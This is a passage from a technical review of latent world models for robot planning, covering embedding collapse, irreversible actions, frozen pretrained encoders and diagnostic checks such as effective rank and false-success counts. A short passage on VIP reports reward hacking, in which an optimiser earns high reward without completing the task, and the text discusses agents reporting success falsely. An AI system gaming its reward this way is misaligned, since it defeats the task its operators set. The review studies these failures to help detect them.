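A planner needs the embedding to distinguish the outcomes of different actions. *AVL-JEPA* points out that variance and distribution penalties cannot test for this, because they depend only on the batch of embeddings and not on which action led to each one. A batch of varied scenes can have a low penalty even if pushing left and pushing right from the same state lead to nearly the same predicted embedding.

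The paper describes the preference for static features through the benefit of keeping a component $u$ of the embedding:

$$\Delta R(u) = \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, u] \rVert^2.$$

Here $Y$ is the future embedding, $X$ is the other information available to the predictor, and the benefit is the reduction in the smallest possible prediction error. A persistent background can bring a large benefit because it directly reveals much of the future embedding, whereas an action's effect may depend on a complicated interaction with the current state.

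The formula takes the target $Y$ as given, but in LeWorldModel the encoder also produces the target. If the encoder has dropped the cube's position, the target no longer contains it, and restoring it to the input alone may not reduce the loss. The loss may therefore not train the encoder to recover the information it dropped.

The researchers tested whether predicted changes reflected physical ones by trying the same 12 action sequences from each of 100 simulator states. For every pair of sequences, they compared the distance between the predicted latent changes with the distance between the physical outcomes. On the TwoRoom navigation task, the rank correlation between these distances was 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for AVL, their modified version of LeWorldModel.

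AVL keeps SIGReg and trains in two stages. The first stage adds an action-prediction loss. The second freezes the action-prediction network, adds noise to some of the input images, and trains the model to predict the same clean future from them. The action loss remains active, so the encoder cannot ignore the noise by discarding everything the actions change.

On clean images, the benefit was small or absent. The table gives success rates in percent over ten evaluation seeds.

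| Model | TwoRoom | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 88.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 73.2 |
| Action prediction only | 92.8 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 69.1 |
| AVL | 93.2 | 96.0 | 85.2 | 78.2 |

With strong image noise, success rose from 15.3% to 81.5% on Push-T and from 65.7% to 88.7% on TwoRoom. Training on noisy images could explain part of this improvement even if the original encoder had kept the necessary information.

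A separate test shows the effect of action prediction more clearly, because it includes the first-stage model, which had never trained on noise. When noise was added on Push-T, the action sequence with the largest predicted effect stayed the same in 45.3% of cases for LeWorldModel and 76.0% with action prediction. On TwoRoom, the figures were close, at 58% and 60%. Action prediction made the predicted consequences more stable on Push-T, but the noisy training seems to have mattered more on TwoRoom.

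### Steps that cannot be undone

Omissions are especially harmful when they hide changes the agent cannot reverse. An agent can slide a cup back into place but may be unable to set it upright once it tips over. If the embedding of a tipped cup lies within the success threshold of an upright one, the agent would report success even after making its goal unreachable.

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, a small-scale preprint by a single author, examines this problem in four simulated environments with 32-by-32-pixel images. A cup can tip over, an agent can walk off a cliff, a box can get stuck against a wall in the puzzle game Sokoban, and a pendulum can fall. All methods use the same encoder architecture, predictor, data and number of updates, and differ only in the objective that trains the encoder.

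The proposed objective, Sense, uses a directed distance from embedding $x$ to embedding $y$:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\ y_i - x_i).$$

Only coordinates that increase contribute to the distance, so the distance between two states can depend on the direction. If an upright cup has the embedding $(2, 0)$ and a tipped one $(0, 0.1)$, the distance from upright to tipped is 0.1, but the distance back is 2.

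Sense trains the encoder with a contrastive InfoNCE loss, using $-d(x \to y)$ as the score and a random later state from the same trajectory as the positive. Tipped cups follow upright ones in the data, so training shortens the distance from upright to tipped. Upright cups never follow tipped ones and appear only as negatives for them, so training lengthens the distance from tipped to upright. The loss doesn't require labels for irreversible steps.

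The preprint measures how well each embedding separates irreversible steps from other steps that change the state. A step's score is the distance back to the previous state for Sense, and the Euclidean length of the step for the other methods. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random irreversible step scores higher than a random one of the other steps, so 0.5 is chance.

| Objective | Cup | Cliff | Sokoban | Pendulum |
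|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow target network | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| VICReg | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Sense with a symmetric distance | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Sense | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The effective rank (a soft count of the dimensions in use) was 25 to 32 out of 32 for VICReg and LeWorldModel, and 6 to 18 for Sense. The embeddings that used the most dimensions were therefore not the best at separating irreversible steps.

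An embedding can distinguish irreversible steps from reversible ones and still have a low AUC, because nothing in the other objectives makes irreversible steps longer. The slow target network scored 0.05 on Pendulum. Reversing its ranking would give 0.95, so the embedding separated the steps well but made the irreversible ones shorter.

Planning tests this more directly. With goals three steps away, VICReg and LeWorldModel succeeded in at least 96% of trials in every environment. In the preprint's next trials, the goals were up to 40 steps away, or 15 in Pendulum, but the planner still searched only three steps ahead. At the farthest goals, Sense failed in 0% of Cup trials and 1% of Cliff trials, while the three other methods failed in 38% to 52% of Cup trials and 41% to 76% of Cliff trials, mostly through irreversible events. Sense also had the lowest failure rates in Sokoban (4%) and Pendulum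 (33%).

Even when the true physics replaced the learned predictor, LeWorldModel and VICReg failed in 54% and 46% of Cup trials, and in 42% and 41% of Cliff trials. These failures therefore came mainly from using their latent distances to choose actions. A short search can succeed near the goal, but farther away the action that most reduces the latent distance may lead over the cliff.

The contribution of direction is less clear. During planning, Sense uses a symmetric measure, the sum of the distances in both directions, so direction can improve planning only through its effect on training. At the farthest goals, 33% of Cup trials and 7% of Cliff trials ended in an irreversible event with the version trained with a symmetric distance, and none did with Sense. In Pendulum, the rates were 20% and 22%, respectively, so direction made no clear difference.

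Sense also learns only what happened in its training data, which can differ from what is physically possible. That data came from a random policy, which often reversed ordinary movements by chance. If every recorded robot had driven from the corridor to the charging dock and none had driven back, the loss would treat docking as irreversible, like tipping a cup. A planner could then avoid the dock even though the robot could leave it at any time.

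## Does a frozen pretrained visual encoder avoid the problem?

An encoder whose weights never change cannot collapse during control training. Some designers therefore freeze an encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs or videos and train only a predictor or policy. The input $f(o_t)$ and the target $f(o_{t+1})$ of the self-predictive loss are then fixed, so the predictor can lower its error only by predicting better. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* describes this as ordinary regression with no risk of collapse. The goal space is also fixed, so a success threshold means the same thing throughout training and stored rewards stay valid.

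Freezing also makes the prediction error more informative, because the encoder can no longer lower it by shrinking its embeddings. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained many predictors on frozen encoders and compared their prediction error with their planning success during training. The average rank correlation between low error and high success was 0.86 on Push-T, 0.81 on a navigation task with a wall, and 0.47 on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

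But freezing an encoder also preserves its faults. If pretraining did not require it to distinguish two states, their embeddings may lie close together, and training the predictor will not separate them. For example, an encoder trained to recognise cups in photographs may not encode a two-centimetre change in a cup's position. Maes and colleagues point out more generally that freezing avoids collapse but limits the representation to what the pretrained encoder can express.

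### Planning on DINOv2 features

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds a world model on DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a copy of itself. DINOv2 divides an image into small square patches and encodes each as a vector. DINO-WM keeps all these vectors and trains a transformer to predict the next set from recent sets and the actions. Its planner minimises the squared distance between the patch vectors predicted for the end of the plan and those of the goal image.

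DINO-WM's planner reached 90% of its goals on Push-T and 92% on a task with a two-joint arm. The best of three competing world models, all trained without rewards, reached 32% and 64%. DreamerV3 did slightly better than DINO-WM on the two navigation tasks. Each success rate comes from 50 start-goal pairs.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the encoder with each of three alternatives that describe the whole image with one vector: DINO's own summary vector, a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and R3M, which was pretrained on human videos. The table shows success in percent, except for the rope column, which shows the mismatch between the final and desired shapes of a rope over 10 trials (lower is better).

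| Frozen features | Maze | Wall | Two-joint arm | Push-T | Rope mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, global vector | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 1.08 |
| R3M, global vector | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 1.13 |
| DINO, global vector | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, patch vectors | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 0.41 |

All four encoders were good enough for the maze. On the other tasks, the patch vectors performed much better, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a global vector loses spatial detail. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance, because using patches also gives the predictor more detailed input.

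Zhou and colleagues trained decoders to draw the predicted future and scored how much the drawings differed from the real images. On the wall task, the score was 0.002 with ResNet features and 0.0016 with patches, yet planning succeeded 12% of the time with ResNet and 96% with patches. The ResNet vector may contain the agent's position, but the position may have little effect on the distance. Alternatively, the score may barely change when a small dot is drawn in the wrong place.

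### What a patch distance measures

A simplified example shows what patches add. Suppose an image has 200 patches and a cup fills one of them. Adding or removing the cup changes that patch's vector by a squared distance of 1. A change in lighting shifts all 200 vectors in the same direction, each by a squared distance of 0.01. The table compares the full set of patch vectors with their average, which is the simplest global vector.

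| Difference from the goal image | Squared distance, all patches | Squared distance, average vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cup one patch away | 2 | 0 |
| Cup ten patches away | 2 | 0 |
| Cup out of view | 1 | 0.000025 |
| Cup in place, new lighting | 2 | 0.01 |

The average vector is the same wherever the cup is on the table, so any positive threshold accepts every position. Comparing the patches separately distinguishes the goal from every other position, but a cup one patch away from the goal gives the same distance as a cup ten patches away, so the distance doesn't indicate which way to push the cup. Pushing the cup out of view even halves the squared distance, because only the patch where the cup should be then differs from the goal.

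Real encoders are less extreme, because each patch's vector also depends on its position and surroundings. But Terver and colleagues saw a failure resembling the last case. On the wall task, a planner that followed the gradient of the latent distance sometimes moved the agent to the edge of the image, where it got stuck. They attribute this to a local minimum of the planning cost and do not examine whether the agent's partial disappearance caused it.

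### Near misses with a robot arm

The most direct evidence of poor separation also comes from Terver and colleagues. On Metaworld, a robot arm guided only by frozen visual features got close to its goal and then oscillated. They explain that small movements near the goal hardly change the embedding distance, so the planner cannot distinguish a near miss from a success.

Adding measurements of the arm's own position to both the predictor and the planning cost raised average success across four evaluation setups from 29.7% to 39.2%. In the planning cost, the distance between these measurements had a weight of 0.1. Some of the gain may come from better predictions. The measurements cover only the arm, so they cannot show that a cup is slightly away from its target position.

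Terver and colleagues recorded the distance to the goal while the arm reached around a wall, using both a small and a large version of DINOv2. The relative differences in distance were about ten times smaller with the large version. For example, if the distance fell by 50% along the way with the small encoder, it would fall by only about 5% with the large one. They suggest that the larger encoder stores more information about each image, which leaves two states of the same scene closer together.

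Average success on Metaworld fell from 29.7% to 19.4% with the larger model. Weaker separation could explain the drop, but Terver and colleagues point out that the larger model also has a wider predictor and received fewer updates per weight. But on recordings of real robots, larger encoders gave better plans. Weak relative separation in one simulated scene is therefore a poor reason to reject an encoder for real images.

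Some failures with frozen features come from wrong predictions, not from poor separation between states. In one bin-picking task, the predicted states showed the gripper lifting the object, but the simulated arm moved to the target without it, so the plan's final embedding was already wrong when it was compared with the goal.

### Video features and V-JEPA 2-AC

Pretraining on video might suit control better, since video shows how things move. V-JEPA learns by hiding regions of a video and predicting their embeddings. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *V-JEPA 2* (2025) then freezes the encoder and trains a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of robot recordings from the DROID dataset. The predictor receives past frames, actions and the position of the robot's hand.

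The resulting planner grasped and moved objects with real Franka arms in new environments, without rewards or training on the specific task. For these tasks, people supplied images of intermediate subgoals, so the embedding distance only had to guide the arm to the next image. However, a false match at one subgoal could start the next stage too early, for instance by lifting the gripper before it has closed around the cup.

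Terver and colleagues compared DINO and V-JEPA encoders of the same size, with the same number of patch vectors per image, and DINO performed clearly better. They attribute this to DINO's sharper boundaries between objects. V-JEPA spreads information about an object over many overlapping patch vectors, whereas with DINO only a few change when the object moves. This would make movement easier to predict, and it could also make displacement have a larger effect on the latent distance, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

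Comparisons between complete systems are less clear. The table shows results for models trained on DROID. The first column is a score for how closely the planned arm movements match real recordings, and the other two are success rates (%) in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen.

| Model | Real recordings | Reaching an object | Placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 39.4 | 19.1 | 21.7 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | 42.9 | 16.2 | 33.1 |
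| Terver and colleagues' model | 48.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 |

Their model uses a different predictor and a newer DINO encoder, DINOv3. Its lead on real recordings is much larger than the variation during training, but the kitchen results varied by 7 to 17 points, so they do not establish a ranking. The choice of distance also affects the scores. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 42.9 on the recordings with a squared-error distance and 38.5 with a sum of absolute differences.

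### Embedding distances as robot rewards

A frozen encoder can also supply rewards without a world model. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, an encoder designed for this purpose and trained on Ego4D, a large collection of videos of everyday human activity. A robot is then rewarded for each reduction in Euclidean distance between the embeddings of its current camera image and a goal image.

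VIP's pretraining treats the last frame of a video clip as the goal $g$. With $d(o) = \lVert f(o) - f(g) \rVert$, the loss for a clip is

$$L = (1-\gamma)\, d(o_0) + \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\bigl(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\bigr)\right],$$

where $o_0$ is the first frame, $o$ and $o'$ are consecutive frames before the goal, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The final formula in the paper reverses the signs of the last two distances. This appears to be a slip, since the version above follows from the paper's own derivation.

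VIP's pretraining penalises complete collapse. A constant encoder makes every distance zero and has a loss of 1. If $d(o)$ instead equals the discounted number of steps to the goal, the exponent is zero at every frame, and the loss for a clip of $n$ steps is $1 - \gamma^n$, which is 0.33 for $\gamma = 0.98$ and 20 steps.

A frozen encoder pretrained to order the frames of a clip by time remaining gives less protection against near misses, because its loss never compares a successful attempt with a failed one. Suppose the training videos show people closing drawers completely. The frame with the drawer a centimetre open comes just before the end, so the loss places it close to the goal. This correctly reflects the time remaining, but a robot that stops there has left the drawer open.

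Ma and colleagues tested frozen encoders on simulated manipulation tasks. A standard trajectory optimiser using VIP's reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 45% with a larger search budget. The other pretrained encoders did worse with the larger budget. Ma and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the optimiser found behaviour that earned a high reward without completing the task.

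Searching more plans can make a false match to the goal more likely, even if the encoder stays the same. Suppose one plan in 1,000 ends in a state that looks like the goal to the encoder but is not. A search over 100 random plans includes such a plan about 10% of the time, and a search over 10,000 almost always does. If the false match has a smaller distance to the goal than any real success in the sample, the optimiser selects it. Testing an encoder with a weak planner can therefore miss faults that a stronger planner will expose.

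R3M, the video encoder in the DINO-WM comparison, also learned from Ego4D. Ma and colleagues say it was trained using written descriptions of the videos and a contrastive loss that gives similar embeddings to frames that are close in time. They found that existing pretrained encoders could work well as inputs to a policy even when distances between their embeddings made poor rewards.

VIP also supported learning on real robots from as few as 20 recorded trajectories per task. Its reward was useful, but more than half of the simulated tasks remained unsolved even with the larger search budget. Those failures may reflect poor search as well as poor separation. A success classifier like GORDON's could catch some of the near misses that the distance doesn't distinguish from success.

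### Backgrounds and camera positions

If the goal image comes from the same camera and scene as the current image, the background largely cancels out of the distance. It does not cancel this way if the goal photograph was taken elsewhere, and background can make up much of what the features encode. In the frozen features that JEPA-Bisim builds on, for example, most of the variance reflected mainly the background and layout.

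The system is also sensitive to camera position. To use models trained on DROID in the simulated kitchen, Terver and colleagues had to place the virtual camera roughly where the DROID cameras had stood. Otherwise the models could not predict the results of a sequence of actions. Because this was a failure of prediction, it does not show how much the goal distance changed. A direct test would compare the embedding distance when a cup moves five centimetres with the distance when only the camera moves. If moving the camera produces the larger distance, a threshold that tolerates normal camera movement will also accept a cup that is five centimetres out of place.

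### What adaptation can recover

A small trainable network $h$ on top of the frozen encoder $f$ can change the distance to $\lVert h(f(o)) - h(f(g)) \rVert$. This can make the distance sensitive to a feature only if $f$ preserved that feature. In the example of the cup on the table, the encoder $(1.4x, 0.1y)$ shrinks the $y$ coordinate, and $h$ can restore it by multiplying the second output by 10. The encoder $(x, L)$ records the lighting instead of $y$, so no $h$ can recover $y$ from its output.

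Training $h$ also brings back the risk of collapse, because $h$ can map every frozen embedding to one point. JEPA-Bisim therefore needs its variance and covariance penalties even though the network underneath is frozen. Terver and colleagues mention two other approaches from 2026. One trains sparse autoencoders on the frozen features, and the other separates the features that matter for the dynamics from the rest.

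Fine-tuning the whole encoder can recover distinctions that $f$ had discarded, because the gradient reaches the layers that process the image. Slow fine-tuning outperformed freezing in the Atari experiments of Schwarzer and colleagues. But if the reward is a distance in latent space, fine-tuning would let control training alter the goal space again.

Some systems keep learning while they act. *AdaJEPA* describes a planner that carries out the first part of a plan, compares the result with its prediction, updates the model and plans again. A single gradient step before each new plan substantially raised success on a range of goal-reaching tasks. The goal space stays fixed if the update changes only the predictor. If it also changes the encoder, the planner must re-encode the goal image after every update, and it needs a safeguard against repeated updates reducing the prediction error by giving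 different states nearly the same representation.

Designers can also train an encoder on the robot's environment and freeze it before training the predictor. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* does this with its contrastive loss. On TwoRoom, its planner reached the goal in every episode, compared with 91% for LeWorldModel. Training the predictor cannot damage this encoder, which was trained on the states that the robot will meet. How well this works still depends on the loss used to train the encoder. The encoder that Zhu and colleagues tested was also trained on its environment, but it lost track of the ball that the agent controlled.

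## How can collapse of a goal encoder be detected?

Before an agent judges its success by latent distance, someone has to check that the distance is meaningful. Prediction loss is the most readily available measure, but it is one of the least informative.

### Why a falling prediction loss proves nothing

The loss can fall because the predictor has improved or because the encoder has shrunk its targets, as in the slippery corridor. Dividing the corridor's loss, $0.25a^2$, by the variance of the target embeddings, $1.5a^2$, removes the effect of shrinking, since the ratio is 0.17 for every nonzero $a$. But the wallpaper encoder, whose output never varies within an episode, still gets a perfect ratio of zero.

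*UWM-JEPA* (2026), which introduces another latent world model, argues that training loss alone is not a sufficient test for collapse. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a text model whose training loss fell while the effective rank of its embeddings collapsed to 1.57 on validation data and rose to about 500 on training data. Collapse should therefore be measured on episodes that the encoder has not trained on.

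Prediction error is not a good measure of control, even on held-out data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a planner queries the model on states its candidate actions would reach, which often lie outside the data.

### Formulas for spread

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the embeddings of $N$ held-out observations, $\bar z$ their mean, and $u_n = z_n / \lVert z_n \rVert$ the same embeddings scaled to length 1. Three statistics work directly on these vectors:

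- The standard deviation of dimension $j$ is $s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (z_{nj} - \bar z_j)^2}$.
- The mean cosine similarity is the average of $u_m^\top u_n$ over all pairs of different observations.
- Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of $e^{-2\lVert u_m - u_n \rVert^2}$ over the same pairs. It is 0 if all embeddings point the same way and about −4 if they spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions.

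Effective rank uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. Each one measures how far the embeddings extend along one principal direction. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_i \sigma_i$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr).$$

If four normalised singular values are all 0.25, the entropy in the exponent is $\log 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because no singular value is zero. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses effective rank to detect embeddings that have full rank but are concentrated in a few dimensions.

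*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) credits the formula to Roy and Vetterli (2007). It adds a tiny constant to each $p_k$ and uses the resulting statistic, also called RankMe, to choose between image encoders without labels.

Deep reinforcement learning often uses a threshold instead. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the feature rank as the smallest $k$ for which

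$$\frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \geq 1 - \delta,$$

with the singular values in descending order and $\delta = 0.01$. The even spectrum again scores 4, but the lopsided one scores 3, because its three largest values are needed to reach 99% of the total. The same encoder can therefore look nearly collapsed by effective rank and nearly healthy by feature rank.

Two effective ranks may not be comparable if one is computed from singular values and the other from eigenvalues. Zhao and colleagues apply the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred embeddings. Squaring makes an uneven spectrum more uneven, which lowers its effective rank. For example, singular values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of 2.6, while their squares have an effective rank of 1.3.

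### What each statistic misses

The table shows these statistics for five batches of four two-dimensional embeddings. The "raw" effective rank is computed from the embeddings as they are, and the "centred" effective rank is computed after subtracting their mean.

| Embeddings | Standard deviations | Mean cosine | Uniformity | Raw effective rank | Centred effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
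| Square: (±1, ±1) | 1, 1 | −0.33 | −4.40 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiny square: (±0.01, ±0.01) | 0.01, 0.01 | −0.33 | −4.40 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted square: (10 ± 1, ±1) | 1, 1 | 0.99 | −0.05 | 1.35 | 2 |
| Two points on one side: (2, 2) twice, (2, −2) twice | 0, 2 | 0.33 | −1.06 | 2 | 1 |
| Two opposite points: (1, 1) twice, (−1, −1) twice | 1, 1 | −0.33 | −1.10 | 1 | 1 |

Only the standard deviations reveal the tiny square, because the other statistics ignore scale. Even a collapsed encoder can have the highest possible effective rank. If it outputs a constant plus rounding errors, subtracting the mean leaves only the errors, which may be spread equally across all dimensions.

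Subtracting the mean can make embeddings look either more or less collapsed. The shifted square looks nearly collapsed by raw effective rank and by cosine, yet its Euclidean distances are the same as those of the original square. The two points on one side have a raw effective rank of 2 because the formula counts the constant first coordinate as a dimension. The centred version is appropriate for an agent that uses Euclidean distance, since a shared offset cancels out of its distances. The offset does not cancel in cosine similarity, so an agent rewarded by cosine similarity should be checked with the raw similarity.

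The two opposite points have the same standard deviations and mean cosine as the square, even though half the states share each embedding. Uniformity detects this, but it is less sensitive when the states are split among more embeddings. If an encoder maps all states to 1,000 equally common embeddings at right angles to one another, its uniformity is still about −3.95.

The mean cosine similarity compares the embeddings of different states. Tang and colleagues compared the columns of the embedding matrix, which represent dimensions rather than states. Their measure can be zero even when two states share an embedding.

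Sample size also matters, because $N$ centred embeddings have rank at most $N - 1$. Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 observations, and Garrido and colleagues used 25,600.

Like SIGReg, these statistics don't depend on which observation each embedding came from, so they can't show whether the encoder recorded the cup or the lighting. Determining that requires tests that use the true states.

### Distances, thresholds and false successes

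A simple test compares the success threshold with the median latent distance between pairs of held-out observations whose true states differ by more than the task tolerates. In the corridor, the median distance between two different positions is $2a$. At $a = 1$ this is four times the threshold of 0.5, and at $a = 0.1$ it is less than half the threshold.

An encoder can have a good median distance and still make many errors, so the next step is to count false successes, which are pairs whose members differ but still lie within the threshold. For the cup encoder $(1.4x, 0.1y)$, the median distance between two different positions is more than 1.4, yet 17% of such pairs pass the test. All pairs that differ only in $y$ pass. If 300 independent pairs produce no false success, the true rate for that kind of pair is probably below 1%, although a planner that searches thousands of plans may still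 find the exceptions.

Besides counting false successes, the designer needs to measure missed ones, because a threshold near zero eliminates false successes by rejecting almost everything. The designer can do this by comparing different images of the same arrangement, for example under different lighting, and counting how often their distance exceeds the threshold. If some threshold keeps both error rates low, only the threshold has to change; otherwise, the designer has to change the encoder or the distance measure.

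### Variation within and between episodes

Embeddings that cluster by background can pass a test on random pairs, since most random pairs come from different episodes. The share of variance within episodes exposes them:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \bar z_e \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \bar z \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar z_e$ is the mean embedding of the episode that $z$ comes from. The wallpaper encoder scores zero. If the background contributes a variance of 1 and movement contributes 0.02, the share is about 2%.

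*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) uses a stricter test, which measures the share of latent variance that occurs among different futures from the same starting state. It uses 64 starting states with four futures each. This isolates the effect of the agent's choices, whereas an episode also contains changes that happen whatever the agent does. According to the preprint, the values do not rank different architectures.

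It also masks or shuffles the actions given to the predictor. Prediction error rose for every model and task, so all the predictors used the action to some extent. If shuffling had made no difference, either the predictor would be ignoring the action or the embeddings would contain none of the action's effects.

A high share within episodes does not prove that the goal space is good. In the two-ball scene described earlier, the bouncing ball alone could have produced a high share.

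### Probes and pairs that differ in one fact

Probes can test whether the encoder kept a particular quantity. A probe needs its own test episodes, and its error must be small compared with the task's tolerance.

*UWM-JEPA* combines a linear probe with effective rank and counts a model as failed if the probe explains less than 5% of the variance or the effective rank is below 2. One recurrent comparison model failed mainly because of its low rank. A plain feedforward model failed because the probe recovered almost nothing, even though its rank was not especially low. Either measurement alone would have missed one of them. The thresholds are lenient, and a model that passes them may still be unfit for control.

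A successful probe does not show that the distance uses the information. For example, a probe can recover $y$ from the encoder $(1.4x, 0.1y)$, but a change in $y$ affects the distance much less than an equal change in $x$. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present, because a larger network might recover it.

A designer can test the latent distance using pairs of scenes that differ in one fact. In a simulator, the designer can move the cup just beyond the permitted tolerance, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the latent distance between the two scenes. For comparison, the designer can make the same measurement for a change that should not matter, such as different lighting. If the lighting change produces a larger distance than moving the cup, any threshold that accepts the goal under the new lighting also accepts the misplaced cup.

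A rougher version of this test uses recorded data. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) pairs logged states that have different labels. On Push-T, the label records whether each of the block's two coordinates and its angle is above or below its median. On TwoRoom, the label records only the agent's horizontal coordinate, so an encoder that had lost the vertical coordinate could still pass. The two states in a logged pair also tend to differ in several ways at once, so their embeddings may be far apart because of a difference other than the one being tested.

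### Does higher rank predict better control?

Kumar and colleagues found that the feature rank of the last hidden layer often falls in networks that learn values by bootstrapping, which means training each estimate on a later estimate. The drop came after an initial period of training, and the agents' scores generally fell with it. On Atari games with recorded data, only 20 to 100 of 512 components remained active. Making more updates per step of experience lowered both rank and performance. When the researchers trained the network on observed returns instead, the rank did not collapse.

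Adding a penalty on the singular values to counteract the fall in rank improved performance on recorded Atari data. This is better evidence than a correlation that the fall in rank hurts performance, though the penalty may have helped in ways unrelated to rank.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link between feature rank and performance on a larger scale. The link held in a narrow set of experiments with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. When the study included more models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features performed as well as the best agents in the narrow set, and some with high rank performed badly.

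In 256 configurations on two games, rank and score were strongly correlated for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, but not for networks with tanh units. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 without a matching improvement in play. Many ReLU units can "die" and output zero for every input, which lowers the rank and damages the network. In these agents, low rank may therefore have been a symptom of dead units rather than the cause of poor scores.

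A single low reading of the rank is not enough to distinguish a harmless early drop from a late collapse. Gulcehre and colleagues saw the rank drop to single digits within a handful of updates at the start of training, with no harm to the agent. It then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour, and in some runs it collapsed again late in training, often along with the score.

These two studies measured the last hidden layer of a value network, not a goal encoder. Evidence from image encoders is somewhat more relevant. Across 110 models trained with five methods, Garrido and colleagues found that higher rank generally went with better classification within each method, including when the classifier used distances to nearest neighbours. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using it to compare different methods. *LiDAR* (2023)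 objects that rank also counts variation that is useless for the training task. In the image model I-JEPA, rank rose early and then fell, and the model performed best far from the peak in rank. LiDAR therefore discounts this variation before applying the effective-rank formula.

Results for latent control are also mixed. Scannell and colleagues saw agents learn less efficiently when their embeddings lost rank, and *JEPA Policy* (2026) reports a clear collapse in a system that imitates demonstrations. Without the action loss, the system's centred effective rank fell from 181 to 24 out of 384, and the cosine similarity between samples rose from 0.021 to 0.918. The cosine similarity is the stronger sign of collapse here, because a rank of 24 might seem ample for a robot arm.

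However, the planning gains of Zhao and colleagues came with lower rank, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that agents with more varied embeddings did not always play better. In an extreme case from *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, the Pendulum encoder with a slow target network had an effective rank of only 1.6, yet the planner reached 82% of goals three steps away. Another test in that preprint required detours around a cliff while searching only one step ahead. LeWorldModel and VICReg, whose embeddings had the highest ranks but did not capture irreversible events, reached none of the goals, while Sense reached 87% with a lower rank.

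*Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains how an encoder can have full rank and still misjudge plans. Suppose the cup's $x$ and $y$ coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in the training data. An encoder that gives every direction the same variance outputs $(x/2, 2y)$, which has the highest possible effective rank. In latent space, a plan that leaves the cup 1 unit off in $x$ is then 0.5 from the goal, while a plan that leaves it 0.6 off in $y$ is 1.2 away. The planner therefore picks the first plan, even though it leaves the cup farther from its actual goal.

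This matters when the planner cannot reach the goal exactly and must trade one error against another. In a two-dimensional experiment with such goals, Kang and colleagues reduced the random noise in the dynamics by a factor of 30. Prediction improved substantially, but the planner's actions remained about 0.16 worse than the best available ones on a normalised scale. Letting the variances differ between directions improved planning over LeWorldModel in all four of their visual environments, although larger differences did not always help more.

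A sudden fall in the embedding's rank is a good reason to inspect a training run, especially when earlier runs of the same method kept a higher rank. Once the rank is high enough for the embedding to represent the quantities that goals depend on, there is little evidence that a higher rank is better.

### An order for the checks

The checks that take the least effort come first. All of them should use held-out episodes and the same layer, distance and threshold as the agent. The layer matters because the absence of collapse in a projection used only in training is weak evidence that the embedding that defines the goal has not collapsed.

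1. Compute the standard deviations and the median distance between states that differ. A median well above the threshold rules out complete collapse and uniform shrinkage. If it is below the threshold but the distances still rank states correctly, a lower threshold may be enough.
2. Plot the centred singular values and compute the effective rank. Several large values rule out a collapse onto a line. A low rank calls for a closer look, but it is not a failure if the task has few degrees of freedom.
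3. Measure the share of variance within episodes. A substantial share rules out an encoder that records only the background.
4. Train a probe for each quantity that a goal depends on. An error well within the task's tolerance rules out the possibility that the encoder discarded that quantity.
5. Count false successes on pairs that differ in one fact. A low count rules out frequent false readings for that fact. If the probe succeeded but this test fails, the information is present and the distance neglects it, so a success classifier or a retrained distance could help.
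6. Let the agent pursue goals, and record both its own verdict and the true outcome. Close agreement over many episodes, including some failures, rules out frequent false successes under the search that the agent actually uses.

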